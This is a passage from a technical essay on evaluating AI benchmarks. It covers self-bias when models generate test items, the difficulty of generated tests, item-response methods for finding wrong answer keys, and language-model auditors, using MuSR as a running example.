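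Pooling items from several models accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely through dilution. If seven models write equal shares of a test, each has an advantage on only a seventh of the items. A self-bias of 0.100 should therefore fall to about 0.033 with three generators and 0.014 with seven. The measured values for equal pooling in mathematics are 0.031 and 0.008.

The items themselves improve much less. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the mathematics keys correct before the models reconsidered their answers and 89.2% afterwards. If those judgements are accurate, more than one key in ten is still wrong in a test with almost no measurable self-bias. Pooling spreads the benefit of wrong keys across the models that wrote the items, which puts a model that wrote none at a disadvantage.

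The weights in the last row depend on how closely each generator's test agrees with the pooled test. A generator gets more weight if its test puts the models in a similar order, with similar gaps between their scores. The method then recalculates the pooled scores and repeats the process until the weights settle. Its advantage is that it needs no human-made test. But if most generators have the same blind spot, a generator without it will disagree with the pool and get less weight.

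Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. A wrong answer key can therefore favour models closely related to the one that wrote it, and some with no known connection to it. Adding more generators does little to cancel this bias if they make the same mistakes.

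### Three translators, each ranked first by itself

Some tests have no answer key because a model scores the responses directly. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text scored all three translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues turned the scores into ranks, with 1 the best. The average ranks are low because many translations tied.

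| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude did so by the widest margin, although it came last on both of the others.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias here as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the test favours the model that wrote it. Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.550, Gemini's is −0.261 and GPT-4.1's is −0.294. The average rank on the other two tests is a rough estimate of a model's true rank, since the models that wrote those tests have biases of their own.

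To separate writing from judging, Xu and colleagues used an independent translation-rating program to score the same kind of test. Self-bias fell to −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT-4.1 and −0.093 for Claude. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from judging its own work, while most of GPT-4.1's came from the texts it wrote. MuSR doesn't use a model as a judge, so only the smaller, writing-related bias is relevant to it.

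The texts suggest how a model can benefit from writing the test. The models are weak in these languages, and each relied on its own narrow set of phrases. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, some four-word strings kept recurring. One Aymara text about mobile phones degenerated into one word repeated dozens of times, and Gemini translated it into a clean sentence about finding information and entertainment. When translating its own garbled Bemba texts, Gemini kept the repetition in English 81.1% of the time, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4.1 and 94.6% for Claude on the same texts.

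Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias from writing. Xu and colleagues compared each model's 50 most repetitive texts with the 50 that least resembled its other texts. The bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and went from −0.205 to slightly above zero for Claude.

When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero and was never statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring for MuSR, which is in English.

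### When a program sets the key

GPT-4 wrote the stories in MuSR and scored highest of the models that Sprague and colleagues tested. This alone doesn't show that the test favours GPT-4, because GPT-4 was probably also the most capable of those models and would have come first on a fair test too.

MuSR's design prevents the main source of self-bias. The program Φ computes each answer from the gold facts, so GPT-4's own wrong answers can't enter the answer key. When a story fails to support the recorded answer, there is no obvious reason why GPT-4 would guess that answer more often than other models do.

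The protection is incomplete because GPT-4 also wrote the commonsense facts and may accept its own weak inferences more readily than other models do. This is a milder form of the same problem, since the shared mistake would be in a reasoning step instead of the final answer.

GPT-4 also chose many of the details and all of the wording. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, choice of questions and style together added 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. The seven models that Sprague and colleagues tested average 55.8% on the mysteries. Taken as proportions of that average, the two biases would give GPT-4 about 2.5 and 0.8 points, while its lead over GPT-3.5 is 18.8 points. The comparison is crude because the bias figures come from short questions and different models, but the bias would have to be many times larger to explain the lead.

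Other developers restrict the generator further. For *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand body movements in video, Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in fixed question templates, while rules derive the right and wrong answers from annotations of the footage. The developers also remove questions that Gemini and at least one of three other models answer correctly without the video. This should reduce any advantage Gemini gets from its own phrasing. It could even leave Gemini slightly worse off than models that had no part in the filtering, because some questions it guessed correctly are gone.

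### The mysteries that GPT-3.5 wrote

Testing directly whether a benchmark favours the model that wrote it requires items written by a second model. The 50 mysteries that Sprague and colleagues generated with GPT-3.5 can be used for this, although many contain invalid deductions.

| Solver | 250 mysteries by GPT-4 | 50 mysteries by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
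| GPT-4's lead | 18.8 | 18.0 |

If each model had an advantage on mysteries it wrote itself, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 should be smaller on GPT-3.5's mysteries than on GPT-4's, by the sum of the two advantages. It is 0.8 points smaller. With a solved example in the prompt, the lead falls from 16 points to 12.

Neither result says much, because 50 mysteries are too few. If we treat the four scores as independent, the standard error of the change in GPT-4's lead is

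√(0.804 × 0.196 / 250 + 0.616 × 0.384 / 250 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 50 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 50) = 9.7 points

The 95% range for the combined advantage then runs from about −18 to +20 points. This makes a very large self-bias unlikely, but the check can't distinguish a ten-point bias from none. Narrowing the range to five points either way would take about 1,200 mysteries from each generator.

Testing on more mysteries from GPT-3.5 still wouldn't reveal an advantage that OpenAI's models share, because both generators and both solvers in this comparison are OpenAI's. Sprague and colleagues also tried generating mysteries with Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral's Mixtral, but neither could follow the instructions for building reasoning trees. Current models from several companies should be able to.

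Testing the effect of the prose alone would take less work. A developer could keep the gold facts, trees and answer keys, and have a second model write a new story for each item. Both stories for an item would share the same logic, so differences in the difficulty of the underlying cases would cancel out. Having the second model write the trees as well would also test the effect of GPT-4's assumptions.

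Larger cross-checks exist for programming tests. For *DevBench* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate problems. *DevBench* estimated how much a model's chance of passing changed when the model and the generator came from the same company, after allowing for differences between the models, generators and kinds of problem, and found no systematic favouritism. Model rankings on the three sets correlated at 0.91 or higher.

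*UniCode* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.984 between six models' scores on problems written by OpenAI's o4-mini and on 104 problems written by DeepSeek-R1, and found no significant self-bias. But the correlation can stay high even when a test favours the model that wrote it. Suppose six models would score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on an unbiased test, and the fifth gains ten points on a test it wrote. It then ties with the best model, yet the correlation between the two sets of scores is still 0.983.

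A check for favouritism should look at the rank of the model that wrote the test. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, has a published version written by GPT-5.5 and a parallel one written by Claude Opus 4.7. It found a bias only for the model that had written the conversations, and the other models' ranks barely moved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither version, came first on both. *BenchBench* (2026) had models from several families both design and take tests, and found that models had a measurable but usually modest advantage on tests from their own family.

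Given these results, an easy precaution is to leave the model that wrote the test out of the ranking or mark its score as provisional. For MuSR, that means being cautious about the scores of GPT-4 and, to a lesser extent, other OpenAI models. Self-bias is less likely to distort a comparison between two models from other companies.

### Are generated tests easier?

A test can be fair between models and still be worse than one that people would have written. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP requires counting, comparison and arithmetic with figures in a passage. Both include edited versions of passages or questions, which show whether a model that gets one version right can still answer correctly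 after a small change.

Gill and colleagues revised their prompts several times to get valid questions. The instructions written for human workers did badly as prompts, so the researchers broke the task into steps and filtered the results. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the final DROP questions valid, meaning that they followed the original guidelines.

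Gill and colleagues then asked 16 language researchers to compare generated and human-written material without telling them which was which. The researchers generally preferred the generated edits to CondaQA, but ties were common and some margins were tiny. For edits that change how a negation is worded, the generated version won about ten comparisons and lost six. For edits that change what a negation applies to, it won twelve and lost eleven. On DROP, where the edits add a step of reasoning to a question, the researchers preferred the human-written edits.

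Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well partly because they were simpler and kept more closely to the definitions the researchers had in front of them. That simplicity may also have made the tests easier. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the words of the answer match the key.

| Model | CondaQA: human | CondaQA: generated | DROP: human | DROP: generated |
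|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. Human annotators supplied the answers, so GPT-4-Turbo's own mistakes cannot explain the gap. However, Gill and colleagues kept only questions on which at least two of three annotators agreed. This filter may account for some of the gap, because questions that people disagree about tend to be hard.

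The DROP gap is probably exaggerated. The human-written sample consists of questions for which earlier researchers had written edits, and these were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. The generated questions may therefore be about as difficult as ordinary DROP questions. Gill and colleagues found no such discrepancy for CondaQA, so there is stronger evidence that its generated questions are easier.

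These scores also allow a small test of self-bias using an answer key set by people. If the five models serve as their own reference group, Yuan and colleagues' formula gives GPT-4-Turbo, the generator, a self-bias of −0.050 on CondaQA and +0.026 on DROP. It gained less than most of the other models on CondaQA and slightly more on DROP, which is roughly what chance would produce.

Gill and colleagues conclude that the generated version of CondaQA is unreliable even for ranking models. GPT-4o goes from last on the human version to first on the generated one, and Llama drops from first to third. But the generated set has only 59 questions, and the gap between the best and worst models is about five questions. On DROP, with 66 generated questions, the five models rank in the same order on both versions.

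### What agreement with a human-written test can establish

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) report a more favourable result in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They took 100 passages from each of 12 existing datasets, had models write new questions about them, and compared models' scores on the new and original questions. With five generators pooled, the rank correlation was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the accuracy figures was 0.74, with each model's score on each dataset counted separately.

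The accuracy correlation depended heavily on the choice of generator. It was 0.82 with Llama 4 Maverick alone but only 0.28 with GPT-4.1 mini, which put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model answered nearly all of them correctly. Pooling generators didn't guarantee a high correlation either. When the same five generators wrote questions without answer choices, the rank correlation fell to 0.61.

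Llama 4 Maverick reworked the human-written questions in 11 of the 12 datasets, adding wrong answer choices and rewording any question that made sense only next to its passage. Some of the agreement could therefore come from features that the reworded and generated questions share. Majurski and Matuszek also ran a test without that weakness, in which an open model from OpenAI wrote questions from textbooks to match six subjects in MMLU-Pro. The correlations were 0.78 for accuracy and 0.83 for rank.

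This contradicts Gill and colleagues less than it seems to, because a test can be easier for every model and still rank them correctly. Rankings are also easier to reproduce when the models differ greatly in strength. Majurski and Matuszek's models range from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and almost any reasonable test will separate those two. The five models that took the generated CondaQA were much closer in strength. A developer who wants to compare this year's leading models should check whether the rankings agree for models of similar strength.

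High agreement shows that a generated test measures something related to what the human-written test measures, but not that its answer keys are correct. If 10% of the keys are wrong and every model matches those wrong keys at the same rate, each model's score on the faulty test is 0.9 times its score on the sound items plus a constant, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1. Majurski and Matuszek read 120 of their textbook questions and found nine (7.5%) that were badly formed or had a wrong answer, which the correlations could not have revealed.

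Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the human-written test may be the faulty one. Yuan and colleagues used HellaSwag as the standard for common sense, even though models can often pick the right endings without reading the passage. A generated test without that flaw might well agree less with HellaSwag, and so look worse by this measure.

MuSR has no human-written counterpart. The puzzles in *True Detective* are the closest, but they don't follow MuSR's rule about means, motive and opportunity, so a low correlation between models' scores on the two tests could mean that they measure different skills. A better comparison would have people write mysteries from MuSR's own leaf facts. If models scored lower on those stories than on GPT-4's, the difference would have to come from the writing, because the facts and answers would be the same.

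## Finding faulty problems from the pattern of models' answers

A developer who has run many models on a benchmark already has evidence about its answer key. On a sound item, stronger models should match the key at least as often as weaker ones. If weaker models match the key on an item but the strongest models don't, the key may be wrong.

The table gives an invented example, with each model's overall accuracy in brackets.

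| Item | Model A (50%) | Model B (60%) | Model C (70%) | Model D (80%) | Model E (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | miss | miss | miss | match | match |
| 2 | match | match | miss | miss | miss |
| 3 | match | match | match | match | match |

Items 1 and 2 have three misses each, so counting misses doesn't distinguish them. Item 1 looks hard but sound, because only the two best models match the key. On item 2, only the two weakest models match it, so the item is worth checking. Item 3 looks fine because all five models match the key, although they could be making the same mistake as whoever wrote it.

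The simplest version of this check counts only the best models' misses. D and E both miss item 2, and neither misses item 1. But five models are too few to rely on. If item 2 were a two-suspect mystery so hard that every model guessed, this exact pattern would still have a 1 in 32 chance of appearing, so it would appear in about eight of 250 such mysteries.

### A curve for each item

Counting misses among the best models requires an arbitrary cut-off and ignores everyone else's answers. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, uses all of them. It gives each item a curve that shows how likely a model of any given ability is to match the key:

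P(correct) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the curve changes around b.
- c is the floor, the probability that a very weak model matches the key, which is often the guessing rate.
- d is the ceiling, the probability that an extremely strong model matches the key.
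- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For example, a sound mystery with two suspects might have a discrimination a = 2, a difficulty b = 0, a guessing rate c = 0.5 and a ceiling d = 1. A weak model with an ability of −1 then matches the key 56% of the time, and a strong model with an ability of 1 matches it 94% of the time. If the key names the wrong suspect, the ceiling drops to 0 and the same two models match it 44% and 6% of the time, so the curve falls as ability rises.

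A program finds the values that make the observed answers most likely. It has to estimate the models' abilities from the same answers and the same answer key, so the method works only if most of the key is correct.

### Two competing fits

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) based a test for wrong answer keys on this formula. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses to a request is best. The other three are GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of MATH and of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

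They first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which success clearly correlated with success on similar items. This keeps most suspect items from distorting the scale. They then fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling d fixed at 1 and once at 0, letting a, b and c vary within set limits. An item is suspect if the observed answers are more likely under the curve with d = 0.

Suppose the five models in the invented example have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For item 2, the observed answers have a probability of nearly 100% under the best curve with a ceiling of 0, and about 3% under the best curve with a ceiling of 1.

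Flagging items with low direct estimates of d would be simpler, but most of Land and Bikel's direct estimates were almost exactly 1, which gives little basis for ranking the items. The search also sometimes settled on a poor solution. One item with a wrong key got an estimated ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but comparing the two forced fits flagged it.

Of the 200 items that the fitted curves ranked most suspect, 95.0% had wrong answer keys. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models missed them gave 91.5%. Both figures are precision, the share of flagged items that are really faulty, and leave out ambiguous items. The gap is only seven items in 200, so a developer who can't fit the curves loses fairly little precision by counting misses instead.

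The method flagged 874 items in all. If ambiguous items also count as faults, its precision on the full list was 81.0%, compared with 78.6% for an equally long list from the ten best models.

However, GPT-5.4, rather than people, decided which keys were wrong for these figures. Land and Bikel gave it each item, with up to three strong models' arguments for the recorded answer and up to three for the main alternative. Its verdicts therefore aren't independent of the disagreement that the method measures. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the 114 barely changed the ranking, but this check can't reveal a bias that GPT-5.4 shares with the other models.

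Land and Bikel also read every item above a stricter threshold themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many faults but sometimes endorsed a recorded answer when the item was ambiguous.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of recall, the share of real faults that the method flags. GPT-5.4 judged about 3% of the unflagged items it checked to be faulty. If that rate holds for all 18,290 unflagged items in the fit, the method missed about 550 faults and caught about 710, for a recall of 56%. The true figure is probably lower, because this estimate leaves out faults that GPT-5.4 also missed.

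### Where the bad keys came from

The most common source of faulty items was the rule used to construct them, when the recorded answer followed the rule but wasn't the better answer. RM-Bench has many examples. Its makers took pairs of responses in which one was meant to be better, then had models write short and long versions of each. To test whether models prefer style to substance, the hard items always pair a short version of the better response with a long version of the worse one, and the short version is recorded as correct.

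Some of the short versions are useless. For example, one task is to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The recorded answer only restates the task in one sentence, while the supposedly worse response has a working program. The method flagged 32% of the hard chat items that it fitted.

Other answer keys contained errors copied from an older benchmark. In one GSM8K problem, a man and his neighbour each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The recorded answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the choices.

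The remaining flagged items had no single best answer. In one of them, a language model created this fault by adding a choice to a human-written question. The question asks how viruses most commonly kill cells, and its original key was that they trigger the cell's self-destruction. When the list of choices was expanded for MMLU-Pro, GPT-4-Turbo added that the cell bursts, an answer textbooks also support.

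These benchmarks contain enough model-written material to suggest that the method works on it. Models wrote the responses in RM-Bench, where the method flagged 596 of the 10,324 items (about 6%), out of 874 flags across all the benchmarks. It flagged only 26 (0.4%) of the 6,211 items from MATH and GSM8K, whose questions and answer keys people wrote. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since RM-Bench reuses the same request in several items and often asks for a judgement of quality instead of a number.

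MuSR could have the same kind of fault as RM-Bench, because its program picks the murderer without checking the finished story. If the evidence in the story points more strongly to the other suspect, strong models should start to choose that suspect.

### What experts found among the flagged items

Truong and colleagues had people check the flagged items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. If that score captures everything about a model's ability, then a model that does well on one item should tend to do well on any other. An item that goes against the rest is suspect. They measure this in three ways:

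- Tetrachoric correlation measures how closely success on two items goes together, treating each right or wrong answer as a hidden continuous quantity that did or didn't cross a threshold. They average it over all the item's pairings.
- Item scalability measures whether the item's links with all the others are stronger than chance would produce.
- Item-total correlation measures how closely success on the item goes with the total score.

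They used the tetrachoric correlation to choose 50 suspect items from each of nine benchmarks and had people with relevant expertise review them, including two medical professionals for the medical tests. The reviewers confirmed that 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty on the benchmark where the method did best, and a smaller share on each of the other eight.

A faulty problem can give lower scores to models that understand it better. In one confirmed case, a safety test asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher.

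An earlier review of GSM8K had marked 88 of 997 questions as faulty. Truong and colleagues' three measures found these questions sooner than two simpler measures did, but each of the three missed some, and they flagged different questions. The team's expert also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier review had missed.

Revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from third lowest to second place. Wrong answer keys may explain only part of this rise. The researchers examined the first 100 questions and found about 30 faulty ones. Of these, 28 had a problem with the grading program, which could mark "$7.00" wrong because the recorded answer was "$7". A multiple-choice test like MuSR largely avoids that problem, so correcting its answer keys would probably change the ranking less.

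An item without a fault can still have a low correlation with the rest if it needs a different skill. MuSR's developers should therefore compare mysteries with mysteries and object stories with object stories, even though this leaves only about 250 items in each group.

### When every model fails

Every model may fail an item because the answer key is wrong or because the item is too hard. Comparing the models' answers with guessing helps to tell which. On a two-suspect mystery, models with no idea who did it should still pick the recorded murderer about half the time. Both of Land and Bikel's forced curves can then flatten out near 50%, so neither has much advantage over the other and the item ranks low. If nearly every model picks the other suspect, guessing can't explain the result.

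A hard question can look faulty even when its answer key is correct. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions, and they treat all six as false alarms because experts had written and checked the questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so no analysis of right and wrong answers can tell the two apart. The experts may also have been wrong about some of the six.

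MuSR's mysteries are prone to this problem because the innocent suspect has two incriminating facts and an odd habit. Sprague and colleagues read a small sample of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and found that the models sometimes accused a suspect only because of a strong motive, ignoring the rule that the murderer must also have a means and an opportunity. If most strong models did this, the method would flag sound mysteries in which the innocent suspect had the better motive.

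Looking at which wrong answer each model chose can help identify faulty problems. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to every answer choice, using 189 models and 14 benchmarks. They found that knowing which wrong choice a model picked roughly doubled the information an item gave about the model's ability. When strong models miss a team allocation item with three choices, they are probably confused if they split between the two wrong choices, but if they all pick the same one, the answer key is worth checking. This adds no information for mystery items, which have only one wrong suspect.

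Even when models agree on one answer that differs from the key, this is weak evidence that the key is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A developer who replaced disputed keys with the majority's answer would introduce new errors, so a flag is only a reason to read the item.

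Items that every model misses also need separate handling, because Land and Bikel drop any item on which all the text-writing models gave the same answer. They read the 27 items that all of those models had missed and judged that 22 had wrong keys and five were ambiguous, so by their reading none was simply too hard. On a test closer to the limit of what models can do, more of the items that every model misses could be sound.

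### Errors that look like correct answers

Land and Bikel dropped another 1,658 items because all of those models matched the key. Most of these items are surely easy and correct, but comparing the models' answers cannot detect a wrong key that every model matched.

This limit matters most when a language model wrote the test, since models taking a test tend to repeat the mistakes they made when writing it. In MuSR, a program sets the answer key, so the main risk is faulty evidence, which GPT-4 wrote. In the casino mystery, for example, a model that accepts GPT-4's weak evidence that Harry was there at the time of the murder will accuse him and match the key. If stronger models accept that evidence more readily, the item's curve will rise as it would for a sound item.

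Models from different companies also make overlapping mistakes, so using a mix of them is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on questions with three wrong choices each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simpler case, in which two models judge whether the same statement is true. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false statement is

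p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false statements, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept the same 13.0% of false statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this shared error rate to 11.1%. Lowering each model's error rate to 20%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 9.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Shared errors were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one kind of classifier, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another. The models judged short factual claims rather than stories, but the results suggest that choosing accurate models matters more than choosing unrelated ones.

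A varied group of models is more useful for catching errors that only the generator makes. If GPT-4 accepts a bad inference and most other strong models reject it, their answers will still flag the item as long as GPT-4 and related models are a small minority of the group.

The flagged items can then be used to test for self-bias. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score responses, matched the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest it may have been trained on the benchmark's labels or on data tuned to it. MuSR's developers could compare GPT-4 with equally strong models in the same way. If GPT-4 matched the flagged keys far more often, those keys probably depend on assumptions peculiar to GPT-4.

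### Running the check on MuSR

Nobody appears to have published a search that uses patterns in models' answers to find wrong answer keys in MuSR or a similar benchmark of generated stories. Neither Land and Bikel nor Fei and colleagues used MuSR, and Truong and colleagues don't list it with the answers they released for 21,905 items.

In the closest study, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response model to 18 open models' answers on 2,399 items from MuSR and three other benchmarks. They wanted to know why models with similar scores succeed on different items, and they didn't look for wrong answer keys.

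Their results show a possible source of false alarms. In a larger analysis of another benchmark, one model got all 122 questions right when the answer was "yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "no". Another did exactly the reverse. Such habits can make a sound question look faulty if they are common among the stronger models. Across the four benchmarks, models' success was more strongly linked to the position of the right answer when the researchers scored the letter of a choice instead of its text. MuSR's developers could reduce the problem by shuffling the suspects' order between runs.

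The check also needs many models, so it works best on a benchmark that has been in use for some time. By then, its faulty items may have affected published rankings. The alternative is to do a pilot run before release. To test how small the group of models could be, Land and Bikel kept only every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth model in order of ability. The table shows precision among the 100 most suspect items, again leaving out ambiguous ones.

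| Method | 114 models | 57 models | 29 models | 15 models | 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two fits | 98.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 71.0% |
| Misses among the ten best | 89.0% | 88.0% | 86.2% | 84.7% | 75.0% |

About 30 models would therefore be enough for a useful pilot, or roughly 23,000 answers for MuSR. With 15 or fewer models, the simple count does about as well as the fitted curves. These figures are probably optimistic for MuSR, because Land and Bikel picked their 100 items from over 19,000, and the worst 100 of MuSR's 756 would include weaker cases.

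Truong and colleagues are more demanding, recommending 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. On GSM8K, their precision rose with both the number of models and the number of organisations behind them. Variety matters because near-copies of a model add little information. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard contained 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of family and size.

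A diverse panel thus provides more information per run, though it still needs many answers. It helps with very hard items only if at least some of its strong models can solve them, so developers should repeat the analysis as better models appear. It exposes mistakes peculiar to the generator much better than mistakes that most models share. To find shared mistakes, developers have to check items where every model's answer matches the answer key, either by hand or with an AI auditor that reads the story itself. The pattern of answers doesn't show which of these items to check, so a random sample is the sensible place to start.

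## Using language models as auditors

A language model can do some of the work of reading items for faults. In an AI audit, the model receives an item with its answer key and reports any faults it finds, with evidence. The audit needs no answers from other models, so a developer can run it before releasing a benchmark.

### How a model audits one item

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that uses AI agents, which are language models that can open files and run commands. A collector agent downloads the benchmark and gathers each item's question, recorded answer, any reference solution, and the code that grades responses. An auditor agent then checks this material against a rubric.

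The rubric's main test is to imagine five competent people who see only the question, and judge whether most of them would produce an answer that the grading code accepts. An item is faulty if they would fail because they couldn't tell what answer was required, but not if they would fail only because the work is hard.

Suppose an agent is asked to sort some records, but the grading code accepts only descending order by a field that the instructions don't mention. The auditor would report a fault in the instructions, cite the file that holds the grading code, explain that correct solutions will fail, and suggest stating the order in the task. It would also rate the severity as minor (1) if a competent person could overcome the fault with some effort, or major (2) if no amount of expertise would be enough, such as when information is missing or the answer key is wrong.

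In static mode, the auditor sees only the item and its grading materials. Trajectory mode adds records of agents attempting the task. Static mode suits MuSR, where a model only has to read a story and pick an answer.

### Flags on a quarter of the tasks

Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to run static audits on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model reported at least one major fault in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share of tasks with a reported major fault ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. The benchmarks did not include MuSR.

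The 25.7% is the rate of flagged faults, whether or not they were confirmed. The audit produced 14,024 major findings, and people checked 56 of them by hand. They judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. But those 56 came from 12 prominent benchmarks, and the auditor may be less reliable on the others. In one called PrefCleanBench, it reported major faults in 115 of the 116 tasks. This could be due to a flaw in the whole benchmark's design or to a single misunderstanding that the auditor repeated across tasks.

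### Checking the auditor against known faults

To measure how many faults an auditor misses, a researcher needs a list of faults from a source other than the auditor. Wang and colleagues used lists from three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2 tests agents on command-line tasks, and its maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults. BixBench tests bioinformatics, and experts had corrected 24 faults in a set of 50 tasks. ScienceAgentBench tests scientific data analysis, and its authors had confirmed 12 faults.

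The table gives strict figures, which count a finding as a match only if one fix would resolve both it and the listed fault.

| Benchmark | Listed faults | Recall | Findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 66.7% | 24 | 58.3% |
| BixBench | 24 | 62.5% | 28 | 50.0% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83.3% | 27 | 40.7% |

The lists are short, so the recall figures are rough. Finding 14 of 21 faults is compatible with a true recall of about 45% to 83%. The set-up also differed from the large audit, with Claude Opus 4.6 auditing Terminal-Bench 2 in trajectory mode.

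The auditor's precision looks poor, but the figure is a lower bound because it is measured against an incomplete list of faults. Any real fault that the maintainers missed counts as a false alarm. On Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' fixes didn't touch. Wang and colleagues read the 11 findings on seven of those tasks and judged eight fully correct, though all eight would have counted as false alarms against the maintainers' list.

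The lower bound applies only to the findings in the table, which all concern tasks with a listed fault. Most false alarms should occur on tasks with no listed fault, so precision across a whole benchmark could be lower.

Precision can be much higher when the faults are simple. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions of GSM8K, with their answer keys and sample responses, and reported 98% precision in finding the invalid questions. In most of the roughly 30 faults, the grading program had marked a correct response wrong, which is easy to spot when the response and the key are side by side.

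### Scores without the flagged tasks

When Wang and colleagues removed every task that the trajectory audit had given a major or minor flag, average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and by 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but one system rose from 15th to seventh and another fell from fifth to 13th. These moves reflect small differences in score, since the systems in fourth to 15th place all scored between 87.5% and 88.3% after the removal.

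Removing only the tasks with major flags had a smaller effect. The top 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified gained about five points, and most moved by no more than two places.

Higher scores don't prove that the flags were right, because removing hard but sound tasks would also raise every score. An auditor that reads records of failed attempts might flag a task just because agents failed it. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that on most benchmarks the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed. It therefore wasn't simply flagging failures, though it may still be more likely to find fault with difficult tasks.

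### BenchGuard's five auditors

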